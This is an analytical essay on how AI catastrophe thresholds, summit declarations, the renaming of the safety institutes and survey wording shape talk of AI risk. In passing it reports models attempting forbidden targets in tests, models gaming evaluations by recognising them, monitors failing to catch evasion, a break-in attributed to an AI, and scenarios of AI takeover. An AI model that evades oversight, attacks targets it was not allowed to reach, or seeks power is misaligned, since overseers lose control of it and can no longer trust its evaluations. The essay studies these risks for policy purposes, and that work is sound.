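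OpenAI now has another threshold because it has to comply with both Californian and European law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, defines systemic risk to include the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The company notes that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. If that framework's "thousands" of people means 2,000 and its "hundreds of billions" of dollars means $200 billion, its threshold is 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for money. The new document also covers "harmful manipulation" (including attempts to undermine democratic processes), which restores part of what OpenAI removed in 2025.

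### How large is a catastrophe?

OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is the largest in the table. If "thousands" means 5,000 people, the world's population of a little over eight billion is about 1.6 million times as large. The population is about 160 million times as large as California's threshold of 51 people killed or injured.

The crash of one large airliner could kill enough people to reach California's threshold for catastrophic risk. Hurricane Katrina, which killed well over a thousand people and cost around $170 billion, is near the lower end of OpenAI's "severe harm". Scholars of global catastrophic risk often reserve "catastrophic" for events that kill something like a tenth of humanity, which is about 16 million times California's threshold. People discussing catastrophic risk from AI could therefore mean different things without noticing.

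Each definition also implies an exchange rate between people and money. SB 53 treats $1 billion in damage as equivalent to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $20 million per person. OpenAI's figures give about $100 million per person if "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion. These rates may be unintentional, but they affect which events qualify. A cyberattack that destroys property without hurting anyone reaches SB 53's threshold much more easily than OpenAI's.

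### Why drafters wanted numbers

Numerical thresholds make it easier to impose a legal duty. A judge can more easily decide whether a company's plan deals with a risk of killing more than 50 people than whether the company has worried enough about humanity's potential. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow such plans, and the state can seek penalties if they don't.

The first public dispute over SB 53 was about what OpenAI's own safety framework required of a model that the company treated as High for cybersecurity. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune, the group said OpenAI hadn't followed its own safety commitments, which SB 53 had made legally binding. OpenAI disputed this. Nobody had to show that a disaster had happened or was likely. The law's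 damage figures determine which risks a company's framework must cover, but most of the enforceable duties are in the framework itself.

Drafters also wanted claims they could test. "Measurable" is one of OpenAI's five criteria, and it is easier to test whether a model can find unknown software flaws than whether it will end civilization. But such tests measure an ability, so somebody still has to estimate how an attacker would use it, how well the victims would defend themselves, and how many people would die. A precise threshold can make this estimate look more scientific than it is.

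People who disagree about extinction can also agree on a threshold for damage. Bruce Schneier, who had skimmed over the word "extinction" in the 2023 statement, could have signed a sentence about thousands of deaths without explaining himself afterwards. Legislators can require a plan for preventing attacks on the power grid without first deciding whether superintelligence is possible.

These thresholds don't cover every developer. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) reproduces the bill's opening findings, in which the legislature accepted that models from smaller companies might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

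### What the numbers leave out

California's statute classifies both the death of 51 people and the death of everyone as catastrophic, with no higher category for extinction. A company that reports "we manage catastrophic risk" may have excellent precautions against a $2 billion cyberattack but no idea what to do about a superintelligence, and an outsider can't tell that from the term.

Irreversibility mostly disappears as well. Bostrom had made it part of the definition of existential risk, but a factory can be rebuilt after $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's criterion "instantaneous or irremediable" keeps part of the idea, but harm only has to be one or the other, so a sudden accident from which everyone recovers within a year counts as much as a permanent loss of power. The permanent loss would also have to meet the other criteria, including the one about deaths or economic damage.

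In case B, an AI seizes power and people live on in comfort. If nobody dies and the economy grows, OpenAI's figures don't apply. SB 53 might, because an AI that takes over the world will probably take more than $1 billion in property. The law would then treat the end of human self-government only as a theft of property. If the AI left everyone's property alone, the $1 billion threshold would not be met either.

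Case C, the gradual handover of decisions, involves no single incident, and people buy each system voluntarily. It may show up in the statistics as economic growth. The EU's wording is more promising because it includes fundamental rights and society as a whole. But it covers only risks specific to the most capable models, and in case C the harm may come from thousands of ordinary products together. If regulators applied it to case C, they would also have to show which developer's model caused which harm.

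In case D, a small group rules permanently through an obedient AI. The group might kill thousands of people while seizing power, far more than the threshold in SB 53. But the AI hasn't escaped its users' control and isn't acting without human oversight. Unless the AI gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the coup may fall outside the definition. The definition also excludes lawful activities of the federal government.

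### Do smaller precautions prevent larger disasters?

Supporters of these thresholds can answer that a company doesn't need a separate plan for extinction. An AI that can't get out of its test environment can't take over the world either, and an AI that refuses to help make a virus will refuse whether the virus would kill a thousand people or a billion.

OpenAI's work after the July break-in gives this answer some support. The company isolated higher-risk work more strictly from the internet and introduced automated monitors that examine models' reasoning and actions during training and testing. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI also built tests with tempting targets that a model was not supposed to attack. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach them in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra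 never did. A company could justify all these measures by the harm another break-in could do, and they would also hinder an AI with larger ambitions.

But a model could also get a perfect score by recognizing the test and behaving well because of it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes a top tier for loss of control in which monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". A precaution that works on less capable models may therefore fail on the one that could do the most damage, and earlier good results would not have shown that it would fail, as Yudkowsky argued to Christiano in 2021.

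Some precautions work only if people survive the first failure. After a $1 billion cyberattack, investigators can find the fault, the company can pay a penalty, and other developers can change their practices. None of this is possible after human extinction. A company might reasonably accept a small chance of an accident it could pay for and learn from, yet be reckless to accept the same chance of extinction. A single threshold that covers both outcomes doesn't distinguish between these risks.

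Competition raises a similar problem. OpenAI allows itself to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it says so publicly, and that it remains more careful than the rival. This can make sense for misuse, because a terrorist who can already get the same help elsewhere gains little from a second source. But if the danger is that an AI acts on goals of its own, a second poorly protected AI is another chance for disaster. OpenAI's condition about overall risk ought to rule out weaker safeguards in that case, but only if the company notices that a second model adds more risk there than it does for misuse.

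The reply is weakest for cases C and D. Blocking cyberattacks does not stop a town council from handing its decisions to a reliable AI. Making models more obedient to the people who run them reduces the danger of an AI seizing power, but it could make case D easier.

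## From safety to security in government language

Damage thresholds give lawyers something to measure, but summit declarations are not binding, so the officials who draft them can choose words for other reasons, such as getting particular governments to sign. Governments held four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, and the fourth declaration contains neither "risk" nor "harm". During the same period, Britain and the United States removed "safety" from the names of the institutes they had set up to study AI safety.

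### Four summits

Britain called its meeting at Bletchley Park the "AI Safety Summit". The next three were the "AI Seoul Summit", the "AI Action Summit" in Paris and the "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi. None of these later names included "safety", although according to TIME the series began as a place for governments to coordinate against threats from advanced AI.

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional. The declaration also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This phrase covers both misalignment and loss of control, though "issues" makes them sound like routine technical problems.

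The table shows how often six words appear in that declaration, in two texts from Seoul and in the one from New Delhi. The counts exclude titles but include headings and compounds such as "cybersecurity".

| Word | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul leaders, 2024 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Severe | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
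| Control | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 12 | 8 | 21 | 0 |
| Security | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), ten national leaders and the European Union wrote that "AI safety, innovation, and inclusivity are inter-related goals", but they didn't describe anything that could go badly wrong. The leaders' declarations alone would suggest that the fear of catastrophe had faded within seven months.

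But the next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued a second text at the AI Seoul Summit. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) warns of "severe risks" from models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. It warns of equally severe risks from models that could "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission, and it aims to prevent "misuse or misalignment". This is more specific than anything in the Bletchley declaration. The leaders had left the details to their ministers and to the companies, whose own safety commitments they noted.

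The Paris statement of February 2025 was titled "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". A draft of 30 January was leaked, and Transformer's *Leaked* complained that it barely mentioned AI risks. Business Standard quotes a sentence from the final version that stresses "the importance of reinforcing the diversity of the AI ecosystem". The same article describes the summit as focused on safety and security, so news readers could get opposite impressions of it. Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union signed the statement, but Britain and the United States refused.

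Both signed in New Delhi a year later, as did China, Russia and 83 other countries. The declaration adopted at the AI Impact Summit (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories wrote that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI is foundational to building trust". They dropped "safe" and added "robust" to the phrase leaders had used in Seoul, "safe, secure, and trustworthy".

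The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that officials circulated on 10 February, already has the whole passage in its final wording, so nobody negotiated the word "safety" away at the summit itself. eNCA reported that the organisers delayed the release by a day to collect more signatures. Michael Kratsios, head of the American delegation, had just told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI". The declaration does not govern AI, so he could sign it without contradicting himself.

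Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* treats the sentence about secure and robust AI as evidence that safety still played a part in New Delhi. That reading is fair if "secure" means roughly what "safe" meant at Bletchley. But the signatories wrote about "security in AI systems", which usually means protecting the systems from hackers, and didn't mention harm the systems might do to people.

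Group size alone doesn't account for the change. A group as large as 87 countries often has to settle for a blander text, but the ten leaders in Seoul, who were close allies, signed a milder one than the 28 countries at Bletchley had.

### Two institutes get new names

On 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

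Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, in a statement the UK Parliament published as *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle added that the name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, disagreed. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he objected that the government had previously committed to tackling a wider range of harms through the AI Security Institute, and that it was unclear who would deal with them now.

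By then, "AI safety" had come to include offensive text as well as global catastrophe. By switching to "security", Kyle could drop offensive text and keep catastrophe, and Birtwistle complained about the omission.

The press release doesn't mention loss of control. But Kyle (2025), in *Letter AI Security Institute*, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that Britain "cannot afford to ignore them". He cited Yoshua Bengio's international report. In Parliament he called the institute critical to this mission. So ministers kept loss of control within the institute's remit but left it out of the announcement that most people would read. By June 2026 the AI Security Institute described its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", a phrase broad enough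 to cover both loss of control and criminal misuse. It said it also developed and tested ways to reduce those risks.

The American institute dropped "safety" from its name but did not add "security". On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center would nevertheless test AI for risks to national security. It would also look for hidden malicious behaviour in AI systems from hostile countries, and guard against foreign regulation of American technology.

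The Center for AI Standards and Innovation was to concentrate its tests on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list doesn't include loss of control, though "such as" leaves room to add it. But "demonstrable" tends to exclude dangers that nobody has demonstrated yet, and in June 2025 most officials would have put loss of control in that group. It would be much harder to exclude after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

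Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Both views can be right, because the center stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology and kept testing models with companies (NIST, 2025), but Lutnick had also given it the job of promoting the industry whose models it tested.

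### An attacker in mind

Engineers usually distinguish safety, which concerns accidents, from security, which concerns people who mean harm. In aviation, an engine failure is a safety problem and a hijacking is a security problem. Kyle was talking about security in this sense when he promised to protect citizens from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions".

The term "AI security" works well for case E, where an agent damages several companies before its operators stop it, because the victims need the same defences whether a criminal sent the agent or it exceeded its authority by itself. The term can also cover cases A and B, in which an AI kills everyone or seizes power, if officials are willing to think of the AI as the attacker. Kyle's letter shows that at least one minister was willing to do so.

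Case C, the gradual handover of decisions, has no attacker. Police and intelligence agencies have no reason to investigate a town council that buys a reliable product. In case D, a small group rules through an obedient AI. Security services would try to stop a foreign group or plotters at home, but if the group already runs the government, they work for it.

### "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 the American government changed its name for the technology itself. At the United Nations on 22 September, Donald Trump proposed replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. A week later he ordered federal agencies to make the change in their reports, websites and letters. The order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues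 order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, says the new term captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The newspaper thought the aim was to improve AI's reputation, and cited a poll in which 71% of Americans wanted stricter guardrails.

Trump's order sets a much lower standard for "Super Intelligence" than Bostrom's definition did, low enough to include a spam filter. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains that the term covers whatever American law already calls artificial intelligence, including any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations towards a goal that people have set.

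The federal definition is broad enough to cover spam filters, so an official who applied it to the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* could misread the statement as a call to ban them. Federal agencies also no longer have a separate word for the machine the statement's signatories feared. The definition may change, since Trump's science adviser has until 28 November 2026 to propose one for Congress.

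The new vocabulary had already reached diplomacy. On 25 September the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The United States said both sides had agreed to the term. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of it, but China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The American name describes an ambition rather than a danger, and the Chinese name gives only the subject of the talks. Leaving their fears unnamed may have made it easier for the two governments to agree to talk. In early October Trump chose the head of a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

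On 29 September, the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. The one-page accord can't be enforced in court, but Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and several other executives also met Trump but didn't sign.

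The terms resemble a company's arrangements for financial auditing. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. "Control" here has its accounting sense of a procedure for catching mistakes, which is very different from what Turing meant by machines taking control.

Yet the accord deals with the old worry more directly than the New Delhi declaration does. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, the companies must monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models and make sure the models don't hack into technical systems in unintended ways. Two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, everyone involved would have known what that referred to. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project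 optimism and police yourselves." The optimism is in the title, while the policing covers misuse and unintended model behavior, including the kind of event a European regulator might call a loss of control.

### Elections, embarrassment and evidence

Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024, Trump returned to office in January 2025, and both institutes had new names by that June. The change of government best explains the American institute's new name, because Lutnick's stated reasons were mostly political.

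Changes of government explain the declarations less well. The word "catastrophic" had already disappeared from the leaders' text in Seoul, when Rishi Sunak and Joe Biden were still in office. France had the same president throughout and signed all four declarations. The host seems to have mattered more than the signatories. India organised its text around access, skills and economic growth, and it had to satisfy the widest group of countries.

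Another possible explanation is that governments wanted to keep their distance from people who talk about extinction, but several facts count against it. Carnegie India (2026) describes a move from "existential risk at Bletchley" to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi. That fairly describes the discussion around the summits, but the Bletchley declaration never contained the word "existential", so nobody had to remove it. The New Delhi declaration also leaves out disinformation and bias, which have nothing to do with extinction. Kyle explicitly dropped bias and kept the danger from the models themselves, the reverse of what this explanation predicts. An administration embarrassed by Bostrom's ideas would also probably not have adopted the term "superintelligence", the title of his best-known book.

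The minister's choice of what to put in the press release fits the explanation better. If he wanted to sound sensible, he would mention fraud and child abuse there and leave rogue models for a letter to a committee. But he would do the same if he thought voters cared more about fraud.

The remaining possibility is that officials turned to misuse and national security because those dangers had grown. Kyle wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had shown "a clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months. The United States offers stronger evidence because its language changed again under the same president. In 2025 Lutnick complained about rules made in the name of national security. In June 2026 the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* described "new national security considerations that require coordinated action", and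 in September the president signed a promise about alignment. More capable models and the July break-in are plausible reasons for this change.

Governments were already concerned about misuse before Hogarth's institute changed its name in February 2025. The Bletchley signatories were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and the ministers in Seoul discussed chemical weapons at length. If Hogarth was right that the institute had always worked on security, only its name changed.

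The published texts aren't enough to tell these explanations apart for Britain. Kyle's 18 months include the election, so either a new government or more dangerous models would have led to the same press release. The New Delhi draft of 10 February shows that "safety" had been removed before the delegates arrived, but it doesn't show who removed it or whether anyone objected. Earlier drafts would help answer those questions. For the institutes, it would be more useful to know how many people worked on loss of control before and after the renaming, and what they were allowed to publish.

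## Whether the choice of word changes what people think

People who argue over whether to say "extinction", "loss of control" or "security" assume that the word affects how an audience reacts. Researchers can test this by giving different wordings to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers. Most published tests involve AI researchers or the general public, who are easier to survey than ministers.

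### Three wordings of one question

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 results. Some respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question named the cause in different ways, and nobody saw more than one version.

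| Cause named in the question | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Gave 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The second row is logically odd because the second, narrower wording got twice the median of the first in both years. Any catastrophe that happens because people can't control advanced AI is also caused by advances in AI, so it can't be the more likely of the two. The first wording also covers disasters that the second leaves out, such as case D, where a small group rules permanently through an obedient AI.

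The two questions went to different researchers, so nobody contradicted themselves, but one group might by chance have contained more pessimists. That is a reasonable suspicion about 2022, when only 149 people answered the first version and 162 the second. In 2023, 1,321 people answered the first and 661 the second, and the gap between the means was about 2.7 times its standard error, based on the standard deviations in the paper's 2024 preprint. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur in fewer than one in a hundred surveys.

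The wording probably had an effect, but the medians exaggerate it. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half the group says 10% or more. With the first wording 47% of researchers did so, and with the second 51%, so a difference of four percentage points doubled the median.

One possible explanation is that a stated cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which one group estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, although the first group's flood could have had any cause, including an earthquake. The phrase "human inability to control" may likewise make a catastrophe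 easier to imagine by giving it a cause.

Or the researchers may have read the question as "if humans can't control advanced AI, how likely is extinction or something as bad?" Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that people will be unable to control it, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if so. The question as written calls for an answer of 10%, but she may well write 20%. In that case, her answer would result from an ambiguous question rather than a mistake about probability.

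(The version with a time limit behaved as logic requires. It is narrower than the first, and its mean was a little lower.)

The AI Impacts comparison is the closest thing to a test of how experts respond to "loss of control", but both versions of the question mention extinction. It measured the effect of adding the idea of lost control to the idea of extinction, while campaigners and officials usually want to know the effect of replacing one with the other.

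### Larger effects from smaller changes

Other changes to the questions mattered more. Grace and colleagues also asked everyone to divide 100% among five possible long-run results of machines that outperform people at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023, the mean for the extremely bad result was 9%, compared with 16.2% on a separate question about extinction or disempowerment alone. People answering the five-part question were told to assume that such machines would exist, which should have raised the figure if it had any effect. Having to divide the 100% among five results apparently lowered it.

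Respondents to the same survey gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every *occupation* by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. The blogger Zvi called the survey "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions" in *AI Impacts Survey*.

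The public can be even easier to sway. The preprint cites a study by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked. People who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave much lower estimates. The choice between "extinction" and "loss of control" probably has a smaller effect.

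AI Impacts carried out its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10% for the general wording, up from 5%, and a mean of 18.3%. A fairly small shift in answers again moved the median from one round number to the next, so the doubling doesn't mean that AI researchers became twice as afraid. With the three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with about 47% in 2023.

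About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied. Their answers were more than 18 months old when they appeared, so they don't reflect how researchers reacted to the break-in at Hugging Face. Wording can also explain little of the difference between the answers. According to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more.

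### Researchers before and after the 2023 letters

AI Impacts finished the first of the two earlier surveys in August 2022, before the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction, and ran the second in October 2023, after both. If the statement had persuaded AI researchers that extinction was more likely than they had thought, their estimates should have risen between the surveys.

Researchers' estimates hardly changed on the general wording, where the median stayed at 5% and the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%. On the five-part question, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. These figures can't isolate the effect of the statement, because ChatGPT also came out between the two surveys and may have made some people more hopeful. The statement's organisers mainly wanted experts to learn that others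 shared their worries, which a survey of private opinions doesn't measure.

By contrast, the share of respondents who thought society should give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Nearly all of the increase came before the public warnings about extinction, when researchers were writing about "alignment", "robustness" and "accidents". This fits Dan Hendrycks's view that academics responded better to mild language. But AI also improved enormously between 2016 and 2022, which gave people more reason to want it safe and could explain the increase equally well.

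The 2023 survey contains a cleaner test of the term "AI safety". Half of the respondents to the question about priorities saw a definition with four examples, including work on long-term existential risks and on making AI systems easier for humans to interpret. The other half saw the same list plus research on bias in AI models. Among 1,329 researchers, the difference in support between the two halves was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.56).

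The experiment measured how much priority people say a field should have. David Krueger's complaint was about what people go on to study under a given name, which the experiment didn't measure. Existential risk appeared on both lists, so the experiment also didn't test whether removing it would have made AI safety more popular.

### Does fear of extinction crowd out other fears?

Critics of the 2023 statements had argued that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards. Participants in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its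 immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various risks.

Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Respondents were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risk, whichever headlines they had read. Emma Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come "at the expense of alertness to present problems".

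This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which a person has a fixed amount of worry to share out. But a survey respondent can tick "very concerned" for both bias and extinction, while newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time. Someone could accept every number in the study and still think that summits spent time on extinction that should have gone to discrimination. To test that complaint, researchers would need to count what committees discussed and what funders paid for, before and after the warnings.

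### What the polls asked

On 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the extinction statement appeared, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed American adults about it. Of those surveyed, 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

The reasons people gave for disagreeing hint at how much the word "extinction" mattered. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 23.4% of those who explained their disagreement rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them said it might pose other risks. Since 26% of everyone polled disagreed, that is about 6% of the total. If a milder word had won over all of them, agreement would have risen from 59% to about 65%. Another 8.8% of those who gave reasons said AI would remain under human control, and they would presumably have objected more to "loss of control." These figures are only a rough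 guide, since people don't always know why they disagree, and a milder statement might have lost some of the 59%.

Later polls cover both terms, but the questions describe different events, so they don't directly test the effect of wording. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey for Yahoo News in which YouGov asked 1,770 American adults about both. In that survey, 53% said it was at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% said the same of AI becoming so advanced that humans could no longer control it. An AI that nobody can control might leave humanity alive, as in case B, so people should consider loss of control at least as likely as an AI that escapes control and kills everyone. The ten-point gap may reflect that reasoning rather than the wording.

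Polls taken at different times are just as hard to compare. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. That is more than 53%, but calling something a moderate risk is a weaker claim than calling it likely. Someone who thinks a house fire is unlikely may still consider it a risk worth insuring against. Fear may well have risen during that year, but these two figures don't show that it did.

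Fewer people name AI as an extinction risk unprompted. The Existential Risk Observatory asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and counts "robots" and "computers" as AI but not "technology". In its *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, about a quarter of a sample of 300 named AI. A closed question introduces the idea to people who might not have thought of it for months. Rethink Priorities used both open and closed questions in *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), a survey of about 1,500 British adults, and explained that the better choice depends on what one wants to know. For a politician wondering whether voters will bring up extinction during canvassing, the open question is probably more useful.

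Who answers also matters a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard event that adapted AI Impacts' general question. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, three times that of the AI researchers in 2023. Two small changes to the question may have contributed, but people who chose to attend an event about AI and existential risk were presumably already worried.

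### Changing only the label

A proper test of a label would change only the label. In an earlier survey of the American public, the research centre GovAI asked each person about "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", chosen at random, to see whether the term affected which of ten applications people thought used the technology. A similar experiment on catastrophe could describe case B in one paragraph, call it "loss of control" for some readers and an "existential risk" for others, and ask both groups whether the government should act.

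Without the paragraph, the questions "How worried are you about loss of control?" and "How worried are you about extinction?" would compare opinions about different outcomes, as the Yahoo poll did. Once everyone has read the same description, any difference between the groups must come from the label.

Such an experiment would need about 1,000 people per label to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 59% and 65% agreement, and about 4,000 per label to detect half that difference. Hoes and Gilardi had more than enough participants to test two labels for either difference.

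No published experiment from 2024 to 2026 seems to have tested "loss of control" against "extinction" in this way, or either of them against "global catastrophic risk" or "AI safety". Campaigns often test messages privately, so an unpublished answer may already exist.

The closest recent work compares topics rather than words. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme, while jobs and children were the strongest. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't easily connect the end of humanity with their own lives. Their employers include a campaigning foundation and a communications agency, so the paper is partly practical advice. If they are right, replacing "extinction" with "loss of control" may not help campaigners much, because losing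 control of advanced AI is just as remote from most people's lives as extinction, and is a different concern from a parent's worry about a child's chatbot.

Their result and Hoes and Gilardi's can both be true, because a headline can make people more worried about catastrophe without making them do anything about it. In the Yahoo survey, a majority thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, yet 85% of respondents who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

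Even a perfect experiment on the public would miss much of what officials care about when they choose a term. A minister has to use the term in public, defend it and risk ridicule, whereas a survey respondent reads it once and answers anonymously. Researchers could capture more of this by asking legislators how they think their colleagues would react to each term, though legislators are busy and there aren't many of them.

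Terms also pick up new associations, as "AI safety" did, and "loss of control" may sound less hypothetical after the break-in at Hugging Face. A ten-minute experiment measures only the associations a word has at the time. Repeating it every year with the same wording would show how those associations change, much as AI Impacts' repeated questions show how researchers' forecasts change.

Experiments of this kind can't show whether a term led to a policy or the policy came first. To find out, historians would need drafts, minutes and interviews with the people who chose the words. They might find cases like New York's RAISE Act, where legislators seem to have replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk" because they wanted the same rules as California and adopted its term along with them.
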